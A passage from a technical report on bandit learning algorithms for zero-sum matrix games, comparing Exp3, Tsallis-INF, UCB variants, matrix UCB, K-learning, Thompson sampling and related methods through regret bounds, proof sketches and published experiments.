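The win with Scissors in round 3 illustrates importance weighting. Scissors had a probability of 0.309, so its estimated payoff was 1/0.309 = 3.24, and its weight rose by a factor of exp(0.1 × 3.24) = 1.38. The losses in rounds 1, 4 and 6 left the weights unchanged because a payoff of 0 gives an estimate of 0.

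Many later versions of Exp3 use losses instead of gains. The version in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) adds (1 − x)/p to the chosen action's estimated loss and makes each action's probability proportional to exp(−η × estimated loss), where η is the step size. It doesn't need the γ/m term for its guarantee on average regret. A huge loss estimate can only make an already rare action rarer, whereas a huge gain estimate could make that action the most likely one.

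### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin (2018) designed Tsallis-INF to match UCB's logarithmic regret when payoffs come from fixed distributions and to keep a √T guarantee when they do not. The following version, which Ito and colleagues use for games, takes payoffs between −1 and 1.

1. Start with an estimated total of Gₐ = 0 for every action.
2. In round t, choose the probabilities p that maximise Σₐ pₐGₐ + (2/ηₜ) Σₐ √pₐ, with step size ηₜ = 1/(2√t).
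3. Draw an action from p and observe its payoff r.
4. Add 1 − (1 − r)/p to the chosen action's total, where p is the probability it had. Add 1 to every other total.

The first sum in step 2 is larger when more probability is on actions with high estimated totals. The second is the 1/2-Tsallis regulariser, up to a constant. It is largest when all actions are equally likely, and it rises so steeply as a probability moves away from zero that every action keeps a positive probability. Its coefficient grows like √t, while the difference between a good and a bad action's total can grow like t, in which case the first sum eventually outweighs the second.

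The maximisation has a simple solution:

pₐ = 4t/(λ − Gₐ)²,

where λ is the number above all the totals that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zimmert and Seldin find it in a few steps of Newton's method, starting from the previous round's value. Adding the same number to every total doesn't affect p, so a program can skip the 1s in step 4 and subtract (1 − r)/p from the chosen action alone.

Suppose Tsallis-INF plays Rock in round 1 and loses. Rock had probability 1/3, so the program subtracts 2/(1/3) = 6 from Rock's score, and Rock's probability falls from 33% to about 8%. In a longer match, an action whose mean payoff is Δ below the best is behind by about Δt after t rounds, so its probability is roughly 4t/(Δt)² = 4/(Δ²t). Summed over T rounds, this means the action is played about 4 ln T/Δ² times, and each play adds Δ to the regret. By this rough calculation, the square root suits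 fixed opponents because exploration falls at about the rate that logarithmic regret requires. The learner doesn't have to know Δ or detect that the opponent is fixed.

### Why a predictable learner can lose every round

UCB is deterministic apart from any random tie-breaking. Hartline proves that every deterministic learner has constant external regret per round in the worst case. Suppose there are at least two actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In each of T rounds, the adversary calculates the learner's next action, sets that action's payoff to 0 and sets all the others to 1, so the learner earns nothing. The learner must play some action in at most half the rounds. That action had a payoff of 1 in all the remaining rounds, so playing it throughout would have earned at least T/2, and external regret is therefore at least T/2.

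Hartline's adversary can set payoffs freely. An opponent in a matrix game can only pick a column, but the argument still works in any zero-sum game whose value v exceeds w, the most a single action can guarantee. An opponent who predicts the learner's action can hold the learner's payoff to w or less in every round, while the best single action against the same sequence of moves earns at least v per round on average. The learner's external regret is then at least (v − w)T. In Rock-Paper-Scissors v − w is 1, so a learner whose actions are predicted has regret of at least T.

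UCB1 loses with Rock, then with Paper, then with Scissors. All its averages are now equal, so only the bonus affects its choice, and it plays whichever action it has used least. If it breaks ties in the listed order, it repeats Rock, Paper, Scissors forever, and the opponent replies with Paper, Scissors, Rock. UCB1 therefore loses all of the first 9,999 rounds. Against the same replies, any single action would have won, tied and lost 3,333 times each, for a total of 0, so UCB1's external regret is 9,999.

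The opponent in this example doesn't need to react to UCB's moves. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, an adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can simulate it and write down a damaging sequence before the first round. Here that sequence is Paper, Scissors, Rock, repeated. If the opponent started the same cycle one step later, with Scissors, UCB would win every round. The losses therefore depend on the exact sequence, and finding it requires knowing the algorithm, its tie-breaking rule and the payoffs it will receive.

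An ordinary learner does not have this knowledge, so the theorem doesn't imply that UCB will lose to Exp3 or to another copy of UCB. In a symmetric game without noise, two copies of UCB with the same tie-breaking rule choose the same action every round.

UCB can fail even when the opponent doesn't predict its actions, because its averages can rank the actions wrongly, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example. Zimmert and Seldin studied environments in which the gaps between actions stay fixed but the general level of payoffs changes. In some of their simulations, UCB1's regret grew almost linearly, while Tsallis-INF's stayed logarithmic. Importance weighting helps because it preserves these gaps. In the prisoner's dilemma, L's estimated total rises relative to H's by at least 0.3 per round on average, whichever action the learner plays.

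### Guarantees against any opponent

The proof for Exp3 follows the sum of the weights, W. Each round multiplies W by a factor that depends mainly on the learner's payoff, so W can become large only if the learner earns a lot. But W is always at least as large as the weight of the best single action, which grows with that action's estimated total. Comparing the two gives an expected external regret of at most

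(e − 1)γG + (m ln m)/γ,

where G is the best single action's total payoff. The first term is the cost of random exploration and noisy estimates. The second is the cost of starting with equal weights and learning gradually. The choice of γ that balances them gives a bound of 2.63√(Tm ln m) when T is known in advance.

The next table gives the per-round values of the published bounds for a game with three actions, doubled to fit payoffs between −1 and 1.

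| Algorithm | Bound on external regret | Per round, T = 10,000 | Per round, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Exp3, T known | 5.25√(Tm ln m) | 0.095 | 0.0095 |
| Exp3 with losses, T known | 2√(2Tm ln m) | 0.051 | 0.0051 |
| Exp3 with losses, T unknown | 4√(Tm ln m) | 0.073 | 0.0073 |
| Tsallis-INF, T unknown | 8√(mT) + 2 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

For Tsallis-INF the totals are 1,388 and 13,858. The first is about 0.14 per round over 10,000 rounds, which is still considerable in Rock-Paper-Scissors, so a match of that length is fairly short for these guarantees.

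Exp3 has the smaller upper bounds on regret here, even though Tsallis-INF has the better rate, without the factor √(ln m). The constant in the Tsallis-INF bound is twice that of Exp3 with unknown T, so its bound is smaller only with 55 or more actions. Zimmert and Seldin also give a version with less noisy estimates, whose bound is 0.0078 per round at a million rounds. Actual regret may be much lower than any of these bounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that no learner can guarantee regret below about √(mT)/20 for payoffs between 0 and 1, but this limit is far below the upper bounds.

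A stronger reason to choose Tsallis-INF is that it does well against opponents that turn out to be easy. Against the weak Rock-Paper-Scissors player, its regret bound after 10,000 rounds is about 840, compared with 1,110 for UCB1. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations with fixed payoff distributions and average losses near 0.5, the version with less noisy estimates clearly outperformed UCB1 and Exp3. It came a close second to Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each action and plays the action with the highest draw. But Thompson sampling, like UCB1, had almost linear regret in some of the changing environments. Tsallis-INF is a better default than UCB or Exp3 for a designer who doesn't know what the opponent will do.

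All the bounds in the table are for averages over many matches, and they compare the learner with the single action that has the best average payoff. Regret in a single match can be much worse. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the variance of Exp3's estimated totals can reach order T^(3/2), because the algorithm occasionally divides by a very small probability. *Explore no more* (2015) addresses this with Exp3-IX, which divides by p + γ instead of the probability p and so shrinks the largest estimates. The paper proves a regret bound that holds with any chosen probability. For three actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1, regret in a single match stays below about 2,760 with 95% probability, which is a weaker bound than those in the table.

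### Logarithmic PSMR when the game has a strict pure equilibrium

Ito and colleagues proved in February 2026 that Tsallis-INF has logarithmic PSMR against any adaptive opponent if the zero-sum game has a strict pure equilibrium. In such games PSMR equals Nash-value regret, so the learner's total shortfall from the value of the game is only of order log T. Earlier logarithmic guarantees for this algorithm required a well-behaved environment or self-play.

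The result depends on two kinds of gap. Let rₐ be what the learner loses by playing action a instead of its equilibrium action when the opponent plays its equilibrium action. Let c be the least the opponent can lose by deviating when the learner plays its equilibrium action. In this game the equilibrium is (Up, Left), with value 0, and both gaps are 0.5.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 | 0.5 |
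| **Down** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Let C be the expected number of rounds in which the opponent deviates, and let R be the learner's expected regret relative to always playing its equilibrium action. The proof has five steps.

1. Every deviation would have given the equilibrium action at least c more than the value. Always playing that action would therefore have earned at least cC above the benchmark in PSMR, so PSMR ≤ R − cC.
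2. When the opponent does not deviate, each use of a worse action a costs the learner exactly rₐ. A deviation can hide or reverse this cost, but by no more than 4, because payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The sum of the gaps rₐ over the learner's actions is therefore at most R + 4C on average.
3. For any opponent, Tsallis-INF's regret is at most 19 times the expected sum over rounds of (1/√t) Σ √pₐ, where the inner sum covers the worse actions. Ito and colleagues had proved this inequality in 2025. It means that regret is small if the learner rarely uses those actions.
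4. Let S be the sum of (1 + ln T)/rₐ over the worse actions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines steps 2 and 3 into R ≤ 19√(S(R + 4C)). Solving for R gives R ≤ 361S + 38√(CS).
5. Substituting this into step 1 gives PSMR ≤ 361S + 38√(CS) − cC. The last two terms together can never exceed 361S/c, so PSMR ≤ 361(1 + 1/c)S.

An opponent can mislead the learner by deviating, but the resulting harm grows only with the square root of the number of deviations, while the opponent's own loss grows in direct proportion to that number. The learner's total shortfall therefore stays at most of order log T, however often the opponent deviates.

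The constants in the logarithmic bound are large, and Ito and colleagues did not try to optimise them. In the example game, the bound is 2,166(1 + ln T). After 10,000 rounds this is about 22,000, which is more than the learner could lose. The ordinary bound of 8√(mT) + 2 gives 1,133, and the logarithmic bound is smaller only after about 11 million rounds. The result is therefore better evidence of the algorithm's long-run behaviour than of its likely score in most matches.

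Some dependence on small gaps is unavoidable for an uninformed learner. Ito and colleagues prove this with a game in which Up earns on average 0 against Left and c against Right, while Down earns −r and 1 − r. With r = 0.05 and c = 0.01, Down is worse by 0.05 if the opponent always plays Left. If the opponent instead plays Right in 4.4% of rounds, Down's average rises to −0.006 while Up's is 0.0004, a difference of only about 0.0064. Each observed payoff is either 1 or −1, so the learner needs tens of thousands of rounds to detect this difference.

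The learner also doesn't know whether it faces this game or a copy with the two rows swapped. For about 23,700 rounds, the payoffs are too similar for any algorithm to tell the two games apart reliably, and in at least one of them it must use the wrong row in at least a twelfth of those rounds. The opponent then returns to Left for good, so the learner cannot recover the loss. For small gaps and a long enough match, this gives a PSMR of at least 1/(2,028rc). This lower bound is only about 1 in this example, but it grows in proportion to 1/(rc), as the upper bound does. Unlike the upper bound, it has no log T factor, so the exact rate remains open. An informed learner would see when the opponent plays Right and could tell the two games apart much sooner.

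The equilibrium also has to be strict. In a game where Up always earns 0 and Down earns 0 against Left and −1 against Right, the opponent loses nothing by playing Right against Up. If the opponent plays Right with probability 1/√T, Down becomes worse than Up by an amount that the learner cannot reliably detect within T rounds, and the losses add up to order √T. The same is true of any other algorithm, since the learner can't tell which row is Up and which is Down.

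### Tuning, and how a bad setting appears in play

The payoff range is the first thing to get right. If payoffs lie between a and b, each payoff x should be rescaled to (x − a)/(b − a) before it is passed to UCB1 or Exp3. If UCB1 receives unscaled Rock-Paper-Scissors payoffs, which run from −1 to 1, its bonus is half the size that Hoeffding's inequality requires, and it may drop a good action after a few unlucky rounds. Assuming too wide a range is safer but slows learning. If the assumed range is twice the true one, rescaling halves the gaps between the actions' average payoffs, and the upper bound on how often UCB1 plays each bad action quadruples. The range matters just as much for Tsallis-INF, and *Online Learning* (2019) accounts for it by making the regulariser's weight proportional to the largest possible payoff.

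Published step sizes for Tsallis-INF also differ. Zimmert and Seldin use 2/√t, while Ito and colleagues use 1/(2√t). Both give identical play once the payoffs are rescaled, because Zimmert and Seldin assume a payoff range half as wide and multiply the regulariser by a different constant. Combining the step size from one paper with the regulariser from the other would give a different algorithm.

The original Exp3 needs the length of the match to set γ. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the recommended γ is 0.14 for 100 rounds, 0.014 for 10,000 and 0.0014 for a million. In a match of 10,000 rounds, setting γ to 0.014 guarantees a regret of at most 476. Setting it to 0.14 or 0.0014 raises that bound to about 2,400.

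The two mistakes have different effects. With γ = 0.14, Exp3 finds a good action quickly but keeps playing every bad one in at least 4.6% of rounds, so its regret grows linearly. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that a constant γ leaves a lasting error of this kind, and that the best value in practice depends strongly on the game and the time available. With γ = 0.0014, Exp3 hardly seems to learn. Against the weak Rock-Paper-Scissors player, its weight for Rock after 10,000 rounds is typically only about 2.5 times its weight for Scissors. When the length of the match is unknown, the loss-based version with step size √(ln m/(mt)) avoids both mistakes, as does Tsallis-INF.

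UCB does not need to know the horizon, but the size of its bonus can be adjusted. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi write the bonus as √(α ln t/(2n)), which gives UCB1 when α = 4. Their simple proof of a regret bound requires α above 2, and a more refined one works for any α above 1. Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-Tuned, which replaces the bonus with √((ln t/n) × min(1/4, V)), where V is an upper estimate of the variance of the action's payoffs. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

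The same experiments suggest a way to check an exploration setting before a match. Auer and colleagues ran several related algorithms for 100,000 rounds against fixed payoff distributions and plotted regret against the logarithm of time. Regret grew linearly when the algorithms explored too little, which made the curve bend sharply upwards, and followed a straight but steep line when they explored too much. A designer can run this test for UCB or Tsallis-INF against an opponent with a known mixed strategy, such as the weak Rock-Paper-Scissors player. The test needs several runs because a learner that explores too little may do very well if its first few rounds happen to favour the right action.

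## Choosing a learner that also sees the opponent's actions

An uninformed learner's averages can mislead it because they change whenever the opponent changes its play. A learner that also sees the opponent's action can keep a separate average for each cell of the payoff table. The table stays the same, so each average approaches the true entry however the opponent plays. In the earlier example, where the opponent switches from Scissors to Paper, Rock's 20 wins against Scissors would not make it look good against Paper.

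This approach has two drawbacks. A learner with m actions facing an opponent with k actions must estimate mk numbers instead of m. The learner also controls only the row, so it cannot begin by trying every cell once, the way UCB1 begins by trying every action once. All the algorithms below are for zero-sum games.

### Matrix UCB

O'Donoghue and colleagues adapted UCB to this setting. Their analysis assumes that the table's entries lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise in each payoff has a standard deviation of at most about 1. Let ū(a, b) be the average payoff observed so far in cell (a, b), and n(a, b) the number of observations in that cell.

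1. Before each round, compute an upper bound for every cell: U(a, b) = ū(a, b) + √(2 ln(2T²mk)/max(1, n(a, b))). The average for an unseen cell counts as 0.
2. Treat U as the true payoff table and find its maximin strategy, the mixed strategy p with the highest guaranteed payoff. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.
3. Draw an action from p, observe the payoff and the opponent's action, and update that cell.

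Matrix UCB is a different algorithm from the UCB1 of the previous section. It has one upper bound per cell instead of one index per action, and it usually plays a mixed strategy p. Unlike UCB1, it is not fully predictable, because an opponent who knows the algorithm can calculate p but not the action drawn from it.

The bonuses also work differently. In UCB1, a larger bonus always makes an action more attractive, but in matrix UCB, a larger bonus on one of an action's cells can make the learner play that action less. Suppose that matrix UCB is playing 1,000 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors and has seen Rock against Scissors 25 times and every other cell 100 times. The averages are all correct. The bonus is then 1.16 for Rock against Scissors and 0.58 for every other cell. Adding the same amount to every cell does not change the maximin strategy, so only the extra 0.58 matters. It makes Scissors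 look like a poor choice for the opponent, so the learner prepares for Rock and Paper. It plays Rock 28% of the time, Paper 39% and Scissors 33%, instead of a third each.

The opponent's best reply is Scissors, against which the learner loses about 0.11 per round. But Scissors is also the column with the overestimated cell, and the learner will observe that cell in 28% of these rounds. The opponent therefore can't exploit the error without giving the learner data that help correct it. The proof of the regret bound generalises this argument.

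1. With high probability, every upper bound is at least as high as the true payoff in all T rounds. The exceptions add at most 1 to expected regret.
2. Raising the entries of a table cannot lower its value, so the value of U is at least the true value v. The strategy p earns at least this much in U against any opponent, including the actual one.
3. The learner's expected shortfall from v in a round is therefore at most the expected overestimate in the cell that the two players reach.
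4. This overestimate is at most about twice the cell's bonus, which shrinks like 1/√n.
5. Over n visits to a cell, the terms 1/√n add up to at most 2√n. The total over all cells is largest when the T visits are spread evenly, and it is then 2√(mkT).

Nash-value regret is therefore of order √(mkT) times the square root of a logarithm. Ito and colleagues point out that standard adversarial bandit algorithms have a better guarantee, one that does not depend on k. When each player has ten actions, √(mkT) is about three times √(mT). The original bound therefore gives no reason to prefer matrix UCB to Exp3 or Tsallis-INF, and the case for matrix UCB rests on experiments.

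### K-learning and Thompson sampling

K-learning is a Bayesian alternative that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed alongside matrix UCB. It starts with a prior distribution for each cell and updates it after each observation. Suppose the current distribution for each cell is normal, with mean μ(a, b) and variance s²(a, b). Against an opponent strategy q, the algorithm gives action a the score

Σ_b [q_b μ(a, b) + q_b² s²(a, b)/(2τ)],

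and plays it with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). The first term is the expected payoff and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The algorithm chooses q and the parameter τ together by minimising τ ln Σₐ exp(score/τ), which is a convex problem. Its regret against any opponent is also of order √(mkT) up to logarithms, but this guarantee is an average over games drawn from the prior.

Thompson sampling uses the same distributions more simply. Each round, it draws a complete payoff table at random from them and plays that table's maximin strategy. It works very well in stochastic bandits, but O'Donoghue and colleagues found a game in which it loses a constant amount per round.

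| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | r | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows every entry except r, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose r is 1 and the opponent knows this. Up is then better than Down in both columns, the equilibrium is (Up, Right), and the value is 0. The opponent plays Right in every round.

When the learner draws r = 1, it plays Up. When it draws r = −1, it plays Up and Down with equal probability, which guarantees −1/2, the most it can. The opponent never plays Left, so the learner never observes the true r and its distribution for r never changes. It therefore plays Down in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time, so its Nash-value regret is 250 after 1,000 rounds.

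Matrix UCB avoids this trap because its upper bound for the unseen cell stays high. Once it has learned that Down does badly against Right, it has no reason to play Down. K-learning plays Up from the start. Neither algorithm learns the value of r or needs to.

Thompson sampling fails because its optimism is random. In half the rounds it is pessimistic about r and guards against Left, a move the opponent has no reason to make. Such mistakes are temporary in an ordinary bandit, where Thompson sampling can have high expected regret in a round only if it is also learning about the best action, but in a game the opponent can prevent that learning. In *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021) define a set of optimistic strategies that always includes Thompson sampling in stochastic bandits but not in zero-sum games. Their algorithm solves a convex optimisation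 problem in each round to find a strategy in this set.

The failure depends on an opponent with better information. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) studies centralised self-play, where a single learner draws one table and uses its equilibrium to choose both players' strategies. In the game above, a draw of r = −1 would make both players randomise evenly. They would reach the doubtful cell with probability 1/4 and so discover r.

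Abe and colleagues prove that, for any game with a unique equilibrium, the duality gaps of the strategies played add up to order √T on average, or log T if the equilibrium is pure, and they derive the exact long-run constant. For Rock-Paper-Scissors with noise of standard deviation 1, the total for both players together is about 8.3√T, or 0.083 per round over 10,000 rounds. This makes Thompson sampling a reasonable way to compute an equilibrium when one program controls both sides, but it does not protect a learner that controls only one.

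### Experiments against Exp3

O'Donoghue and colleagues played matrix UCB, K-learning and Exp3 against each other at Rock-Paper-Scissors. They added normal noise with standard deviation 1 to every payoff and averaged the results over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds each. Matrix UCB and K-learning both clearly beat Exp3, and matrix UCB had a slight advantage over K-learning.

Exp3 had less information because it ignores the opponent's actions. The noise was also unbounded, which violates Exp3's assumption that payoffs lie in a known range. And 1,000 rounds is a short match for Exp3, whose exploration rate under the chosen settings was still about 6% at the end. The experiment therefore shows that observing the opponent's actions helps in short, noisy matches, but not that Exp3 is a poor choice for a learner that cannot observe them.

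Their other experiment also had 1,000 rounds and 100 runs, and it used the random ten-by-five games described at the start of this report. They tested the best-response opponent described there and another opponent whose mixed strategy changed at random every 50 rounds. The "single-player" algorithms are the ordinary stochastic-bandit versions.

| Learner | Average payoff, randomly changing opponent | Rounds with a negative payoff | Average payoff, best-response opponent | Rounds with a negative payoff |
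|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player UCB | 1.27 | 14.1% | −1.71 | 100% |
| Single-player Thompson sampling | 1.16 | 15.9% | −1.70 | 100% |
| Exp3 | 1.09 | 9.0% | 0.18 | 19.5% |
| Matrix UCB | 1.00 | 3.4% | 0.30 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.94 | 0.7% | 0.42 | 5.1% |
| Matrix Thompson sampling | 0.79 | 2.3% | 0.03 | 37.4% |

Single-player UCB earned the most against the opponent that did not react to the learner. K-learning earned about a quarter less against that opponent, but it earned the most against the best-response opponent, where single-player UCB earned the least. A designer who cares only about cumulative return and expects opponents that do not react to the learner would do better with a single-player algorithm.

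Matrix UCB and K-learning earn less than Exp3 against weak opponents because they aim for the equilibrium. Against the weak Rock-Paper-Scissors player, Exp3 moves towards always playing Rock, whereas matrix UCB and K-learning move towards randomising evenly. However, their potential losses are smaller if the opponent suddenly changes strategy.

An informed learner can avoid this trade-off. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024) combines optimistic payoff estimates with a no-regret rule such as Hedge, the full-feedback counterpart of Exp3. The rule responds to the opponent's past actions, so the learner can still exploit a predictable opponent.

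### How slowly matrix UCB corrects its mistakes

Matrix UCB's optimism distorts its strategy, and an informed opponent can exploit this for a long time. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff demonstrate this for the two-by-two game mentioned earlier in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1/3 |

In equilibrium, each player uses its first action with probability 1/3, and the value is 2/9. The opponent stays close to its equilibrium strategy for the first half of the match, so the learner observes all four cells, but at different rates. Up against Left occurs in about one ninth of the rounds and Down against Right in about four ninths, so their bonuses differ. In a match of a million rounds, these differences lead matrix UCB to play Up with probability about 0.326 at the halfway point, instead of 0.333.

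The opponent then switches to its best response, Left, and the learner initially loses about 0.005 per round. These rounds give the learner more data on the left column, which moves its strategy back towards equilibrium. The move is slow because each new observation hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of rounds. By a rough calculation, the correction takes about 167,000 rounds, and the learner loses about 355 in total. In general, the correction takes a fixed fraction of the match and the error is of order √(log T/T), so regret is of order √(T log T).

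Maiti and colleagues show that a learner that leaves out the bonuses and plays the equilibrium of its estimated table still has regret of order √T in some 2×2 games, even if it sees a noisy copy of the whole table after each round. To do better, a learner has to use the opponent's actions to adjust its strategy as well as to estimate payoffs.

Their own method for 2×2 games first collects enough data to estimate the equilibrium, then keeps its strategy within a narrow band around that estimate. After each round, it shifts a little probability towards the row that does better against the column the opponent just played. Crossing the band takes about √T rounds, up to logarithms, so an opponent that keeps playing a damaging column soon faces a strategy that does well against that column. The losses before each correction and the gains after it largely cancel, which leaves regret of order (log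 T)².

Maiti and colleagues tested the method on this game in matches of up to 100 million rounds, with 128 runs for each setting. One opponent played its equilibrium strategy for half the match and then a best response, another played a best response throughout, and a third switched between the two during the first half depending on the learner's strategy. In long matches, the new method had lower regret than matrix UCB and Exp3 against all three opponents. The regret of the other two algorithms grew roughly as √T.

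Zhang obtained the (log T)² guarantee for larger games with an algorithm called Optimistic Payoff Balancing. It makes similar adjustments in several directions at once, with smaller adjustments where its estimates are more precise. Until a cell has come up a set number of times, the algorithm uses the maximum payoff of 1 as its estimate for that cell.

The algorithm restarts after 2, 6, 22 and 278 rounds, and its fifth run lasts 65,536 rounds. In a game with three actions per player, this run requires 5,145 observations of a cell before the algorithm uses the cell's average. Until then it treats every cell the same, so it chooses uniformly at random for at least the first 5,400 rounds of such a game. The algorithm settles a theoretical question, but with the published constants it is unsuitable for short matches.

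O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret for each fixed game against all opponents. A (log T)² bound is close to logarithmic but does not disprove the conjecture.

### Maximin-UCB

If a single action secures the value of the game, the learner does not need a mixed strategy and can achieve logarithmic regret with a simpler algorithm, Maximin-UCB, which Ito and colleagues introduced in 2026. Maximin-UCB computes an upper bound for each cell, much as matrix UCB does, and then plays the action whose lowest upper bound is highest.

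The proof of its guarantee is short. Let w be the most that a single action can guarantee, as in the definition of PSMR. If the upper bounds are valid, some action has an upper bound of at least w in every column, so the chosen action does too. Now suppose the players reach a cell whose true payoff is w − Δ. Its upper bound is at least w, so its bonus must be at least about Δ/2. The bonus shrinks as the cell is visited, so this can happen at most on the order of log T/Δ² times. Each visit adds Δ to PSMR, which is therefore at most of order log T/Δ, summed over all cells with payoffs below w.

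The bound holds in every zero-sum game, including those with a pure equilibrium that is not strict, where an opponent can force an uninformed learner to lose order √T. Ito and colleagues compare this bound in two other games with the bound for Tsallis-INF, which does not see the opponent's actions. Here ε is a small positive number, and the equilibrium of both games is (Up, Left).

| Payoffs of Up against Left, Right | Payoffs of Down against Left, Right | Maximin-UCB | Tsallis-INF |
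|---|---|---|---|
| 0, ε | −1, 1 | log T | (log T)/ε |
| 0, 1 | −1, −ε | (log T)/ε | log T |

In the top-row game, the opponent gives up only ε by playing Right against Up, and doing so can make Down look good to a learner that sees only its own payoffs. Maximin-UCB records both Down's good results against Right and its losses against Left. In the other game, the payoff for Down against Right is only slightly below the game's value, so Maximin-UCB may need many observations to rule Down out. It is an open question whether one informed algorithm can achieve the better bound in both games.

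Maximin-UCB is a poor choice when the equilibrium is mixed. Like UCB1, it is predictable, and it could lose every round of Rock-Paper-Scissors and still meet its PSMR guarantee. Matrix UCB is safer if the designer does not know whether the game has a pure equilibrium.

### CoEBL and random optimism

Lin (2025), in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, argues that optimism can be random. Lin's algorithm, CoEBL, borrows random variation and selection from evolutionary computing. For a game with m actions per player, each round has three steps.

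1. Add a random number to the average payoff of each cell. For a cell with n observations, where n is at least 1, the number is normal with mean √(c ln(2T²m²)/(n + 1)) and standard deviation 1/n. An unseen cell has an average of 0 and counts as having n = 1 here.
2. Find the maximin strategy of the resulting table.
3. Switch to this strategy if its guaranteed payoff in the new table is strictly higher than that of the previous strategy. Otherwise keep the previous one.

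Lin proves that for c ≥ 8 and T ≥ 2m², CoEBL's Nash-value regret is of order m√T up to logarithms, the same as for matrix UCB. CoEBL succeeds where Thompson sampling fails because it centres its random draws on an upper bound, whereas Thompson sampling centres its draws on the average, so about half of them are too low. In a Rock-Paper-Scissors match of 3,000 rounds with c = 2, CoEBL gives a cell with 100 observations an average bonus of 0.61, with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

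In the 2×2 game where Thompson sampling fails, CoEBL with c = 8 would give the unseen entry r an average bonus of 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1. This noise is too small to remove the optimism, since CoEBL would treat r as negative only after a draw more than eight standard deviations below the mean. The selection step also changes little, because the new strategy is already the best for the new table and the old one can at most tie with it. CoEBL is in effect matrix UCB with a slightly different bonus and some added noise.

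Lin nevertheless reports that CoEBL beats matrix UCB, Exp3 and a version of Exp3-IX in three games. Each match lasted 3,000 rounds, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 and 50 runs per setting. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, CoEBL's average lead over matrix UCB was between 5 and 10 points after round 2,000. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because the average of 50 runs has a standard error of about 8 points at that stage. That estimate assumes that both players are close to equilibrium and that the score includes the noise, as in Lin's definition of regret.

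The differences were larger in games with many actions. In Diagonal, each player chooses a string of n zeros and ones, and the string with more ones wins 1 from the other. Lin tested n from 2 to 7, which gives each player between 4 and 128 actions. CoEBL beat all three rivals at every size, by 16.2 to 389.8 points, with the largest lead at n = 6. It also won in BiggerNumber, where the higher number wins 1, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one.

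At n = 6, however, Diagonal has 4,096 cells, so a 3,000-round match leaves many of them unseen, and the regret bound would require at least 8,192 rounds. Part of CoEBL's lead could also come from how ties are broken. When many upper bounds are equal, matrix UCB's strategy may depend on the linear-programming software, whereas CoEBL's noise breaks ties at random. Lin also chose c separately for different games, using 2 for Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the proof does not apply, and 8 for the others, while matrix UCB ran with its standard bonus throughout.

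Exp3 and Exp3-IX again had less information. Lin's summary of the algorithms lists only the obtained payoff as CoEBL's feedback, but CoEBL counts observations for each cell of the payoff matrix, so it also needs to see the opponent's actions. Lin left out Thompson sampling because O'Donoghue and colleagues had already found it inferior to matrix UCB. The tests also included no opponent that best responds to the learner's strategy. Running both CoEBL and matrix UCB against such an opponent, with matrix UCB given the same bonus and random tie-breaking, would show whether CoEBL's added noise itself helps.

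## Predicting play between learners in zero-sum games

When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average payoff approaches the value of the game and their average strategies approach equilibrium, but the strategies they use from round to round may never converge.

### Average strategies

Let pₜ and qₜ be the players' mixed strategies in round t, and let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of these strategies over T rounds. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so an action's total against q₁, …, q_T is T times its payoff against q̄. The row player's regret R and the column player's regret R′ are therefore

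R = T maxₐ u(a, q̄) − Σₜ u(pₜ, qₜ)

R′ = Σₜ u(pₜ, qₜ) − T min_b u(p̄, b).

When we add the two lines, the payoffs the players received cancel, which leaves

(R + R′)/T = maxₐ u(a, q̄) − min_b u(p̄, b) = D(p̄, q̄).

The right side is the duality gap of the average strategies. If both players' regret per round goes to zero, so does this gap. The average payoff also lies between v − R/T and v + R′/T, where v is the value of the game.

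The two players need not run the same algorithm, but both must have low regret. Exp3 and Tsallis-INF, for example, would also approach equilibrium on average against each other. Against the weak Rock-Paper-Scissors player who chooses Scissors 60% of the time, Exp3 moves towards always playing Rock. Exp3's regret per round approaches zero, while the opponent's approaches 1.4, because the opponent loses 0.4 per round on average and would have earned 1 by always playing Paper. The gap therefore also approaches 1.4.

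For two Tsallis-INF learners in Rock-Paper-Scissors, the regret bounds given earlier imply a gap of at most 0.28 after 10,000 rounds and 0.028 after a million. These bounds are on expected regret, so they apply to strategies averaged over many matches as well as over rounds. For a single match, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that the average strategies of Exp3-IX learners converge to equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, with high probability.

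Low regret is sufficient for this convergence but not necessary. In fictitious play, each player best responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. As described at the start of this report, an adversary can reduce a player using this rule to earning almost nothing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) recounts that the averages still converge when both players use it in a zero-sum game, but that in the worst case the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/n) with n actions per player. With ten actions, reaching a gap of 0.01 could take 10²⁰ rounds, ignoring constants.

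### Why current strategies can cycle

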